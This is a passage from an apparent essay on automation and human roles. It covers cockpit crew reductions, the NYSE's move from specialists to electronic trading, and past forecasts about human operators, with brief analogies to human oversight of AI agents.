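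Other records gave mixed results. In a voluntary reporting scheme, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often, but three-person crews reported more near-collisions per departure. When a three-person crew spotted another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member had seen it first in 37% of cases, about what one would expect if all three were equally likely to see it first. The third member was therefore evidently helping to spot aircraft. But in a study of landing accidents, the third member had warned the pilot of a deviation in only 2 of the 12 approaches with three-person crews.

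McLucas and colleagues unanimously found that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. They thought two pilots could potentially fly the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 safely as well, subject to certification. ALPA's leaders agreed to abide by the verdict.

The task force's conclusion was reasonable, but the evidence for it was weaker than it sounds. It found the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe", which does not follow. Accidents were rare, the two groups of aircraft flew different routes, and none of the official investigations had considered crew size as a cause. ALPA had wanted the most direct test of whether the third person helped, which was to fly each new type in a simulator with two people and then with three. The task force rejected this because it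 doubted that anyone could measure the difference reliably, and nobody ran the test.

The two-person side did have experience from more than 19 million departures by two-pilot jets in the United States over more than 14 years. If removing the third person had made flying much more dangerous, the danger would probably have shown up in that record. Flying has also become much safer since 1981, although better engines, training and collision warnings make it impossible to isolate the effect of the smaller crew.

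### The 767 loses its third seat

Boeing had offered a two-person cockpit for the 767 in 1980, but planned to build the first aircraft with three seats. After the task force reported, most customers chose the two-person cockpit. Boeing rebuilt the cockpits of about thirty aircraft already in production, and the 767 entered service with two pilots in 1982. The Australian airline Ansett kept the third seat under union pressure. Key.Aero reports that Eastern had agreed to keep a third person on the 757, but the 757 also became a two-pilot aircraft.

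Airlines accepted a late and awkward change because it saved them money. An airliner flies many more hours a year than one person may work, so the airline has to pay for the salaries, training and hotel rooms of several people for each cockpit seat. Boeing had to convert each cockpit only once, and the airline saved the cost of staffing the removed seat for as long as it flew the aircraft.

A computer took over the engineer's monitoring and displayed engine readings and warnings on screens in front of the pilots. Boeing told the task force that automatic systems would monitor the aircraft more reliably than a third person could. ALPA objected that pilots would no longer have all the information continuously available and would have to take on the engineer's remaining duties. Both may well have been right. Instead of an engineer who watched the systems throughout the flight, there was now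 a computer that alerted the pilots when it detected a problem. Like AI oversight plans that leave only the exceptions to people, this arrangement depends on the machine detecting the problem. That was much easier to achieve for engines than it is for an AI agent doing open-ended work, because engine designers could list most of the readings that mattered.

### Why the second pilot is harder to remove

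Manufacturers have since proposed doing without the second pilot for part of the flight. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept, which might let airlines use fewer pilots on long routes. Airbus and Cathay Pacific worked on such a scheme for the A350, and in 2021 were aiming to start it in 2025. "Single-pilot operations" would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

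The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres in 2022 to assess both ideas. They started with a list of situations crews must handle, from a radio call to a fire, and compared how one pilot and two pilots would cope. They also reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots, and put crews in A320 and A350 simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* whether single-pilot cruise could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, and concluded that this "can currently not be demonstrated".

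Incapacitation is the most obvious problem. In an earlier simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with times ranging from 30 seconds to 4 minutes. A copilot can see sweating, odd inputs or closing eyes, and can ask the other pilot what is wrong. The researchers found no instrument that could detect as many kinds of impairment as a copilot can. A cabin crew member could check on the pilot every fifteen minutes but might arrive too late, and a cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

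Tiredness could disable a pilot more often than illness does. In the A320 trials, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Pilots were bored throughout, which is consistent with laboratory studies of long, uneventful watches, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a full crew, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the A350 simulator found it unrealistic for a woken pilot to wait out a fixed recovery time before helping. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on a mask.

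In the A320 trials, pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower. It could become high when a complicated system failed, though this varied a great deal between crews. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as they did otherwise. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the trials did not test the hardest case.

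Almost all participants in the A350 trials worried about losing the second pilot's checks. During a simulated medical emergency, one solo pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together. This is only one case, but it shows the kind of check a machine would have to replace. Software can check whether an entry is within limits, but it is much harder to build software that can check whether a pilot's decision is sensible in a situation nobody planned for. Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for the second pilot's checks.

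They reached this verdict partly because manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to support a solo pilot, so they could not estimate how well those systems would work. They covered single-pilot flight in a separate report, but expected it to require more training than single-pilot cruise. It would also be harder to justify on the points above, because there would be no sleeping colleague to wake.

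The financial case for single-pilot cruise is also weaker than the case for removing the flight engineer, which saved a salary on every flight. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from single-pilot cruise unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they had seen no sign of that.

### Small aircraft with one pilot

Some business jets already fly with one pilot. Some variants of the Cessna Citation 500 series are approved for one pilot if they carry the right equipment, while other, closely related variants require two. For more than forty years, the FAA granted exemptions that let one pilot fly the two-pilot variants. In September 2026, the FAA announced in its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* that it would grant no more and would withdraw the existing ones, citing safety concerns and widespread failure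 to follow the exemptions' conditions.

When the FAA granted the first exemption in 1984, it argued that no data specifically showed single-pilot Citations to be less safe than two-pilot ones, and that an exemption would help produce such data. The task force had reasoned similarly three years earlier, but this time the regulator later changed its mind. A summary published with *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) gives the accident rate with one pilot as twice the rate with two. It also reports that investigators found improper training and falsified records, and that 13 of 14 training providers had their exemptions denied or withdrawn. The summary was automatically generated, so these figures need some caution.

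Even if the FAA's data are right, they don't isolate the effect of the missing pilot, since a badly trained pilot flying alone may crash because of the bad training. Business aviation and Citation pilot groups asked the FAA to publish the data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*), then asked for a 90-day pause and a joint working group. In October Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, acknowledged that the decision had seemed abrupt but said it rested on years of data (AIN, 2026, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*). He also said that extra training and changes to the aircraft could merit consideration (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*). So the FAA has restored a human role in these aircraft but hasn't ruled out removing it again.

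Emergency automatic landing is the best evidence that machines can take over part of the second pilot's job. Since 2020 some small aircraft have carried Garmin's Autoland system. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport, sends controllers an automated radio message about the emergency, lands and stops the aircraft. It was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure on its way to an airport near Denver. The system started by itself, and the two pilots, who were conscious, let it land. Airbus tested automatic emergency diversion and landing on an A350 in 2023.

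Such a system weakens the argument that an airliner needs a second pilot in case the first one collapses. It does much less to guard against mistakes by a conscious pilot, because it takes over only after a person or a machine has detected that the pilot can no longer fly.

### A floor or a delay

This history could mean that two pilots are a stable minimum. Without a flight engineer, two pilots can still check each other, but a lone pilot would have nobody to check their work. The American copilot requirement has lasted since 1931, through the automation of every other job in the cockpit. European rules also require two pilots on all jet airliners, so one country's unions cannot be the whole explanation.

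The other reading is that certification, unions and public trust are only delaying the removal of the second pilot. The flight engineer's job once seemed well protected too. A federal rule guaranteed the seat for 17 years, union contracts kept it on United's 737s long after that, and many pilots believed it made flying safer. Several of ALPA's 1981 arguments for the third crew member, including incapacitation and the catching of errors, are now arguments for the second. According to the chronology in McLucas and colleagues, foreign airlines and the military left the third position out of their first-generation jets in the late 1950s. This suggests that American institutions were keeping the position in place.

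The burden of proof has also moved. The third crew member was removed in 1981, when the data showed no advantage for either crew size, but the second pilot was kept in 2025 because nobody could show that one pilot was as safe as two. The change is defensible because two-pilot jets had a long record before the task force met, whereas single-pilot airliners have none, and a mistake is likely to do more harm when only one person is awake at the controls.

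On present evidence, the second pilot does work that machines cannot yet do, so institutions are not the only reason the job remains. That doesn't make the two-pilot minimum permanent. The flight engineer's job was secure until machines could do most of it, and then it disappeared from new aircraft within a few years.

Better data on the Citations would help separate the two readings. The FAA could compare accident rates for one and two pilots in closely related variants, counting only pilots whose training met the conditions. If flying alone were still much more dangerous, that would favour a floor. Trials could also test whether a machine detects an impaired pilot as quickly as a colleague does and catches bad decisions as often. If a machine passed and regulators still insisted on two pilots, the delay would be institutional. Cargo flights would be a useful test because they have no passengers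 to reassure. If regulators approved single-pilot cruise there first and accidents did not increase, that would begin to suggest that passenger flights keep a second pilot for institutional reasons, as United's 737s kept a third.

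## Stock exchange floors: a case history of trading faster than people

A stock exchange that spends ten seconds on an order may lose the trade to a faster exchange, whereas a pilot who spends ten seconds checking something rarely costs the airline anything. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) kept people at the centre of its trading until 2006, then tried to automate without removing them, but most lost their jobs anyway. About 500 still worked on the floor in 2020. When the exchange sent them home that spring, researchers could measure what difference they had been making.

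### What a specialist did

The NYSE assigned each stock to a *specialist*, a trader who stood at a fixed post on the floor and ran the market in that stock. In 2005 the exchange-industry publisher Mondo Visione retold the story that the job began in 1875, when a broker called Boyd broke his leg. He sat down at the post where Western Union shares traded, and other brokers started leaving their orders with him.

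A modern specialist matched buyers with sellers, whose orders reached him electronically or through floor brokers who walked up to his post. He also quoted the best available bid and offer, and he steadied the price by trading with his firm's own money. If sellers offered 10,000 shares at $20 and buyers wanted only 6,000, he might buy the other 4,000 himself, or lower the price in small steps until more buyers appeared. When a stock fell, he was supposed to keep the fall orderly, but he didn't have to stop it. He also had to fill customers' orders before trading at the same price for himself.

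Much of this depended on reading other people. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), a study based on repeated visits to the floor, describes how a specialist might handle three brokers who each had 200,000 shares to sell. He would tell them to calm down, ask what each needed to do, and look for buyers before letting the price drop.

The specialist did the work, checked it and answered for it, and he also traded in the market he was checking. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American exchanges, accused specialists of trading ahead of customers and of freezing the electronic system that handled small orders. Their firms agreed to pay $240 million to settle with the exchange. The specialists told Beunza and Millo that they had frozen the system because nobody can hold an auction while a machine keeps moving the price. The excuse was convenient but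 probably true, and the same problem came back in 2006.

### Fischer Black's exchange and the NYSE's

In 1971 the economist Fischer Black proposed a fully automated stock exchange. As Beunza and Millo summarise his argument, trading was a form of information processing, and an exchange could be little more than a database of orders. Black didn't think it needed a specialist to steady prices. In an efficient market, the price already reflects what people know, so its next move is unpredictable, a "random walk". A specialist who smoothed such moves would only delay the shift to the right price.

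The NYSE instead automated almost everything around the specialist. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* describes how the exchange automated the reporting of trades in 1966, began routing small orders to the floor electronically in 1976, and put all the specialists' paper order books on screens after the crash of 1987. But a specialist still had to execute the orders. When the NYSE and the regional exchanges linked their markets in 1978, a teletype machine printed the orders on paper. Bill Lupien, who had proposed the link, recalled that they could have made execution automatic but that the NYSE didn't want to. In 1980 its chairman, William Batten, said its technology respected "the crucial importance of human judgment in making execution decisions".

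Specialists and brokers owned the exchange, so they had an obvious reason to agree with Batten. Some evidence also supported their view. Venkataraman (2001), in *Automated Versus Floor Trading*, compared the NYSE with the automated exchange in Paris and found that trading cost 14 cents more per $100 traded in Paris, after allowing for differences between the stocks.

By then, though, much of the work on the floor involved little judgement. The economist Larry Harris, later the SEC's chief economist, said of the early 1990s that computers increasingly processed the orders but specialists "still had to basically press the button". Carty's semi-automatic telephone exchange would have used people in much the same way. Pastina and Labovitz (2017), in *The Hybrid Market*, a memoir by two former NYSE executives, recall a count of more than 45 million keystrokes a day by clerks executing orders.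 Each clerk averaged about two per second. In busy stocks the rate reached seven or eight per second, too fast for anyone to exercise judgement over each keystroke.

### How delay became expensive

The first electronic rival, Instinet, was founded in 1969 and matched large investors' orders by computer. In 1997 the SEC began requiring dealers who received a customer's order at a better price than their own to fill it, display it, or pass it to an electronic venue that would. New venues multiplied, and they paired orders by fixed rules, typically the best price first and then the earliest order, without anyone having to approve the match. At first they grew mainly by trading stocks listed on Nasdaq, the NYSE's floorless competitor. In 2003 the NYSE still handled about 78% of turnover in its listed stocks.

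London's floor had emptied long before. In October 1986 the London Stock Exchange put dealers' prices on screens, and Pastina and Labovitz say that its floor lasted only two more weeks. Dealers no longer needed to stand in the same room, but they still made the trades themselves, by telephone from their offices. London is therefore weaker evidence about automation than it seems.

An older rule gave the NYSE some protection from faster rivals. It discouraged other markets from trading NYSE-listed stocks at prices worse than the NYSE was displaying, even if a person at the NYSE took many seconds to respond. The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) replaced it with a rule that covered all the main stock markets but protected a quote only if other traders could reach it immediately and automatically.

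Suppose a specialist offers shares at $20.00 and an electronic exchange offers them at $20.01. If a computer can trade against the specialist's offer, the electronic exchange generally may not sell to a customer at $20.01 while the cheaper offer is available. But if a person has to accept the trade, the electronic exchange can sell at $20.01 anyway, and the specialist loses the sale despite offering the better price.

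The SEC (2016) later explained that it had deliberately worded the rule to exclude quotes on manual markets. In practice, a market had about one second to respond. According to the SEC Historical Society, the NYSE averaged 14 seconds in 2005, while electronic markets took a second or less. The rule didn't require anyone to leave the floor, but it put slower, human-run markets at a much greater disadvantage.

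Beunza and Millo argue that the NYSE automated because Regulation NMS forced it to. Catherine Kinney, a former NYSE president, said that the exchange would have had to automate anyway, because specialists could never have handled the volume needed to compete. The dates give her some support, since the NYSE filed its first plan on 9 February 2004 and the SEC first proposed the regulation on 26 February. But the SEC had been reviewing the market's structure for years, so the NYSE probably had a good idea of what was coming.

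### The Hybrid Market, 2006–07

The SEC approved the NYSE's "Hybrid Market" in March 2006. In an announcement carried by Mondo Visione, the exchange offered customers a choice between automated trades in under a second and an auction with "the benefits of human judgment and accountability". Specialists could now write algorithms to quote and trade on their behalf, according to the SEC's announcement, *SEC Approves NYSE Hybrid Market Proposal* (2006).

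Machines could now match large orders as well as small ones, while specialists stayed at their posts and continued to hold auctions. People also ran the opening and closing auctions, which fell outside the one-second requirement. If a price moved too far too quickly, it reached a "liquidity replenishment point", where automatic trading stopped and a specialist took over. People were therefore in the loop at the start and end of the day and in emergencies, but competed with the machines the rest of the time.

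They lost that competition. The NYSE's system took about 360 milliseconds to process an order, while rivals needed about ten. The specialists also had a more basic difficulty. An auction gathers orders before setting a price, but the machine traded continuously, so by the time a specialist found a match, somebody else had often taken the other side. "The order walks away from you", one specialist told Beunza and Millo.

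The figures for what happened next measure several different things.

| What the figure measures | Before Hybrid | During Hybrid and after |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of turnover in NYSE-listed stocks | 76% in 2005 | 44% in 2007, 27% in 2009, 24% in 2012 |
| Share of NYSE volume executed automatically | 11% in 2005 | – |
| Share of NYSE trades executed electronically | – | Over 90% in January 2007 |
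| Specialists' and floor brokers' share of NYSE volume | 29% in 2005 | 11% in early 2007, 22% in 2009 |
| People working on the floor | About 3,000 in 2000 | About 1,500 in 2010, about 500 in 2020 |

Beunza and Millo give the figures for turnover and for the share of specialists and brokers. The figure for automatic volume comes from the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2006), and the figure for electronic trades comes from Langton's *NYSE completes Hybrid Market phase III activation* (2007). The job figures for 2000 and 2010 come from the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges*, and the figure for 2020 comes from Flanagan's *Trading Loses 'Color'* (2020).

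In 2005, people executed about 89% of the NYSE's volume, but specialists and floor brokers took part as traders or as customers' representatives in only 29% of it. The two sources may define their terms slightly differently, but the gap suggests that in most trades the human in the loop only paired two orders that had arrived electronically. A machine could do that immediately.

In November 2008 the NYSE turned specialists into "designated market makers", who gave up their advance look at orders and traded by algorithm for most of the day. The 22% figure for 2009 therefore includes trades that software made on their behalf, so the rise doesn't mean that human judgement had recovered. People still ran the opening and closing auctions and took over when prices moved violently.

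Beunza and Millo credit this redesign with stabilising the NYSE's market share and saving the remaining jobs. It probably helped, since people and machines no longer tried to set prices at the same time. But the exchange had already lost most of its business, so its decline would probably have slowed anyway.

The redesign let people keep up their skills by running auctions every morning and afternoon, so they didn't have to wait for an emergency to practise. Beunza and Millo doubted that this would be enough to train a new generation. Any AI oversight plan that leaves only exceptions to people has the same problem, and usually doesn't give them daily practice.

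### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell about 700 points within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. A fund's algorithm had started selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, at a pace that depended on trading volume. High volume usually means that a market can absorb large sales. That afternoon, however, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, were buying the contracts and quickly reselling them, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

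Many of these firms then reached their risk limits and withdrew. In some stocks the only bids left were placeholders that dealers had posted at absurd prices to satisfy a duty to quote, and shares of Accenture, a large consulting company, traded for a penny each.

The NYSE's system switched many stocks to manual trading. Floor brokers ran to the market makers' posts, and several concluded that prices elsewhere had to be wrong because no news explained them. Procter & Gamble fell to $39 on other exchanges but only to $56 on the NYSE. Exchanges later cancelled just over 20,000 trades made at wildly wrong prices. None had taken place on the NYSE, but 4,903 had taken place on Arca, an electronic exchange that the same company owned.

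Beunza and Millo take this as evidence that people made the NYSE more resilient. The comparison with Arca supports their case because it rules out the explanation that the company was simply better run. But most of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, which the NYSE floor didn't handle. Much of the testimony also came from the exchange's lawyer and its traders. Some experts told the Los Angeles Times that the NYSE's slowdown might have deepened the crash and held back the recovery.

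The NYSE's safeguard slowed trading and brought in a person at the same time, so its record can't show which helped. In the futures market, which offers a rough comparison, an automatic mechanism paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Five seconds is too short for much human deliberation, so slowing the machines may have been enough.

A floor trader told the Los Angeles Times that week that "every plane you get into has a human in the front". Regulators nevertheless put more trust in automatic limits. Market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall, had existed since the 1987 crash, but the Flash Crash hadn't been deep enough to trigger them. In 2012 the SEC approved price bands for individual stocks. According to the NYSE's *Trading Hours*, these prevent trades too far above or below the stock's average price over the previous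 five minutes. With a 5% band, for example, a stock that has averaged $100 can't trade below $95, even if traders on the floor think it is worth less.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Price bands act on the market as a whole, while the market access rule, which the SEC also adopted in November 2010, covers the brokers who send orders to it. Their systems must automatically check each order and block it if it exceeds a preset financial limit or looks like a mistake. Software now does most of the checking, but people still choose the limits, review the controls and answer for them, and the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

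The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, nearly collapsed. A technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, obsolete code sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

The SEC found that people had missed several chances to prevent this. Nobody had reviewed the installation. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. A screen showing the firm's positions raised no alarm and relied on someone watching it. Once engineers realized something was wrong, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made matters worse.

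In 2013 Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. More alert staff might have limited the damage, but Knight would still have lost $10 million if they had taken just one minute to diagnose the fault. The SEC faulted Knight mainly for lacking automatic controls that would have stopped the orders before they left the firm.

### The floor closes, March 2020

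The best evidence that people on the floor still contributed something comes from the NYSE's closure of its floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19. Electronic trading continued, and market makers kept their duties and algorithms. But, as Flanagan reported, no person would step in if an algorithm failed to open a stock. Floor brokers, who had handled about a third of the NYSE's orders, had to find other ways to trade.

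*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) estimates the effect of closing the NYSE floor during the pandemic by comparing NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which had no trading floor. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Nasdaq stocks after the closure from the change in NYSE stocks over the same period. If trading costs rose by 30% on the NYSE and by 25% on Nasdaq, for instance, the estimated effect of the closure would be five percentage points, and the rest of the increase would be attributed to the pandemic.

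Brogaard and colleagues found that closing the floor widened spreads (the gaps between buying and selling prices) and increased pricing errors (short-lived departures of a stock's price from its estimated value). The University at Buffalo (2023), where co-author Roesch works, put the increase in pricing errors at 2–6%, so an error of 10 cents would become one of 10.2 to 10.6 cents. The effect on any one trade is small, but it could add up across the whole exchange. The floor later reopened in two stages that brought back different people, and the researchers compared the stages to look for the cause. They concluded that people who meet in person pass on information that algorithms lack.

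In *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy (2020) studied the same closure and found that the closing auction, which accounts for more than a tenth of all trading, generally improved without the floor. Most traders had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could add or change theirs until seconds before 4:00. With the brokers gone, the exchange had matched 84% of the auction's final volume by 3:55, up from 56%. The provisional price it published at that time was also about 31% closer to the final one. Both improvements disappeared when brokers began returning on 26 May.

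The two results can both be right, because a broker may have useful judgement and also an unfair privilege. Hu and Murphy object to the late orders, and the NYSE could end that privilege while keeping brokers on the floor. But the results are hard to reconcile fully, because an early version of the paper by Brogaard and colleagues, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found that the floor helped most around the opening and closing auctions. Both studies also use Nasdaq stocks to estimate what would have happened to NYSE stocks during one of the most turbulent months in the market's history. The NYSE lists more oil companies and Nasdaq more biotechnology companies, and matching stocks by size and price can't remove that difference entirely.

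Reuters reported in *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, a story carried by the Lincoln Daily News, that the floor's closure had caused no significant drop in the NYSE's market share. The people on the floor were probably doing some good, but not enough for customers to go elsewhere when they left, so a human role can be useful and still have very little commercial protection.

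### Who can stop trading today

Several people and systems can stop trading in American shares, and they act at very different speeds.

| Check | What triggers it | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's controls on its own orders | Automatic, before the order leaves | The limits, in advance |
| Price bands | Automatic; a stock stuck at its band for 15 seconds pauses for five minutes | The listing exchange can extend the pause |
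| Market-wide circuit breakers | Automatic, when the S&P 500 is down 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | Nothing at the time |
| Review of mistaken trades | A trading firm's request, normally within 30 minutes | Exchange staff decide whether the trade was clearly erroneous |
| Suspension by an exchange | A decision by its officials | Whether to stop, and when to restart |
| Suspension by the SEC | A decision by the SEC | Whether to stop one stock for up to ten business days, or all trading for up to 90 days if the president doesn't object |

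The automatic checks act first, and people deal mainly with what follows. In March 2020 the market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days. Nobody had to decide whether each fall in prices was serious enough, because people had chosen the thresholds years earlier. On the NYSE, a market maker can still help set the price at which a paused stock reopens, which is one of the few points in the trading day when somebody has time to think.

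These automatic checks work well partly because a price, like an engine reading, is a number that software can compare with a limit in microseconds. A model that reviews an AI agent's actions in place of a person rarely has such a number to check.

Stopping one exchange also doesn't stop the market. On 8 July 2015 a technical fault led the NYSE to suspend trading from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. NYSE-listed stocks kept trading elsewhere, though on worse terms. The SEC found that the average spread for the smallest of these companies rose by 51%.

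## Forecasts of the human operator's role, checked against what happened

Carty and Baker both expected telephone operators to matter for longer than they did. Three other forecasts seem to make the same mistake, though the original texts support this reading less well than the retellings do. Arthur C. Clarke envisioned communications satellites with crews, two economists doubted that a computer could turn left in traffic, and Garry Kasparov thought that people would keep improving on chess programs' play. Other forecasters made the opposite mistake and announced the end of jobs that still exist.

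A forecast counts here only if it has a named author or institution, a dated text, a stated human role and a checkable outcome. Several famous examples only partly meet these conditions.

### Clarke's crew

In a 1945 article in Wireless World, Clarke, then an electronics officer in the Royal Air Force, proposed relaying radio and television from stations 42,000 km from the centre of the Earth. One orbit at that distance takes 24 hours, so a station above the equator would stay over the same spot. He wrote that each station could have living quarters, laboratories and a crew, with regular rockets bringing supplies and replacements.

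Clarke never described what the crew would do for the relay. He imagined a space station that people might build purely for science, then supposed that someone put a transmitter on it. CBS News later reported that he expected crews to replace worn-out vacuum tubes, a sensible concern before the transistor. But Clarke's article also predicted that within a few years uncrewed, radio-controlled rockets would orbit the Earth and send back scientific data.

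John Pierce of Bell Labs proposed an uncrewed relay satellite in 1955, according to *On John R. Pierce, Or The Satellite Has Two Daddies* (2011). In a 1962 essay in American Heritage, Clarke dated the first working relay to December 1958, when an uncrewed satellite transmitted a message from President Eisenhower. Clarke was wrong about the crew, but he didn't argue that the relay needed one and seems to have included it because he was picturing a space station.

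### The left turn

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane twice argued that driving needed people. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. It classed driving through city traffic as nonroutine because it required seeing and moving in ways that "cannot at present" be reduced to such rules.

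A year later, Levy and Murnane were less careful. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they wrote that turning left across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that "it is hard to imagine the set of rules" that would reproduce what a driver does (quoted in Carr, *The Glass Cage*, 2014).

In October 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven themselves more than 100,000 miles on roads in California and Nevada, with a person on board who could take over. In 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a taxi service in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. Its remote staff still handle exceptions by advising cars that get stuck.

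Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down the rules, but engineers trained software on examples instead. In a footnote, the 2003 paper dismisses neural networks and similar software as having played little part in the computer revolution so far. Its other everyday example of a nonroutine task, reading the handwriting on a cheque, was doubtful when the paper came out, because in 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues had described a neural network system that was already reading several million cheques a day.

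### Human–computer chess teams

Kasparov was world chess champion when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. He then proposed that people and chess programs play as partners, and tried it in 1998 against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but with each player using a computer they drew 3–3, because the programs cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

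In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament that any combination of people and computers could enter. Teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers playing alone, and the winners were two American amateurs using three computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov concluded from this result that a weak player using a computer could beat a strong player using one if the weak player had a better method of working with it. He did not predict that teams would stay ahead of computers.

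The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to measure how much people contributed to human-computer chess teams. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the large freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with 849 by chess programs playing alone in the same years. Regan used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's preferred moves. When he instead measured how much each move worsened the player's position, the teams did slightly worse than the programs.

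Both comparisons have flaws. The time limits favoured the programs playing alone. Their best results came from matches that gave them two hours for the first 40 moves, while the teams had 60 to 90 minutes for a whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. Agreement with Stockfish is also an odd test of what a person contributes, because it gives no credit for good moves that Stockfish would miss.

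The economist Tyler Cowen wrote enthusiastically about teams of people and chess programs in *Average Is Over* (2013), but in a blog post that November, quoted in *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013), he suggested that their advantage might be ending. Around 2008, he wrote, the best teams had beaten programs at ninety minutes a game, but 2013 or 2014 "may be another story". People had added nothing for some time at thirty or sixty seconds a game, though they still helped at a day per move. Similarly, traders on the New York Stock Exchange kept their place in the auctions but lost it in continuous trading.

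Kasparov made the stronger claim in April 2017, on the episode of Cowen's podcast titled *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*. Cowen asked whether a person with a set of programs still beat the strongest single program. Kasparov said there was "no doubt about it", although it depended on the operator, and that he would probably bet on the team.

He was probably wrong by then, at least for games of ordinary length. Programs had kept improving, and the teams' advantage over them seems to have lasted about a decade. It is hard to tell when the advantage ended because the largest series of freestyle tournaments stopped in 2008, before the programs caught up.

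### Licklider's interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider forecast a partnership of this kind for intellectual work in general, and expected it to end. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. People would also deal with very improbable events, which Licklider considered one of an operator's most important functions in the systems of his day.

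In 1960, Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then thought only a brain could do. Before that, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would work in partnership. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily important thinking alone before 1980. Based on that estimate, Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

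Almost any outcome would fall within that range, so he deserves credit for expecting the arrangement to be temporary but not for the date. He also openly acknowledged that people remained in some of the large computer systems of 1960 because the designers had set out to automate everything and failed, leaving the operators to do the rest. Operators who have jobs for that reason can expect to lose them when engineers try again to automate the work.

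### People removed too soon

Levy and Murnane begin their 2004 book with forecasters who expected computers to replace people much faster than they did. In 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Johnson that mass unemployment was coming. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin argued that it had arrived. Around the same time, the consultant Michael Hammer expected companies to eliminate many managers, and the sales writer Neil Rackham expected the web to eliminate many sales jobs. None of these predictions had come true by 2004.

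They admired Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, as a forecaster. In 1960 he predicted that the mix of jobs would shift toward face-to-face service work, without mass unemployment. But he also made one of the best-known failed predictions about AI. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1985 they were still far from it.

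Simon's predictions about technology and employment are compatible. He thought people would keep working even if machines could do everything, because people and machines would each specialise in what they did relatively well. He was badly wrong about the technology but mostly right about employment.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made much of modern AI possible, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that software would do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten.

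The ten years have now passed. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology residency places, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly. He said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

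The hiring figures show what happened to the job, but they don't measure how well software reads scans. Many programs could already match radiologists on a single kind of finding, such as one type of bleed, and software has improved a great deal since. But Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been bad even if his forecast about images had come true on time, because radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and sign the reports. Mousa cites a study in which they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

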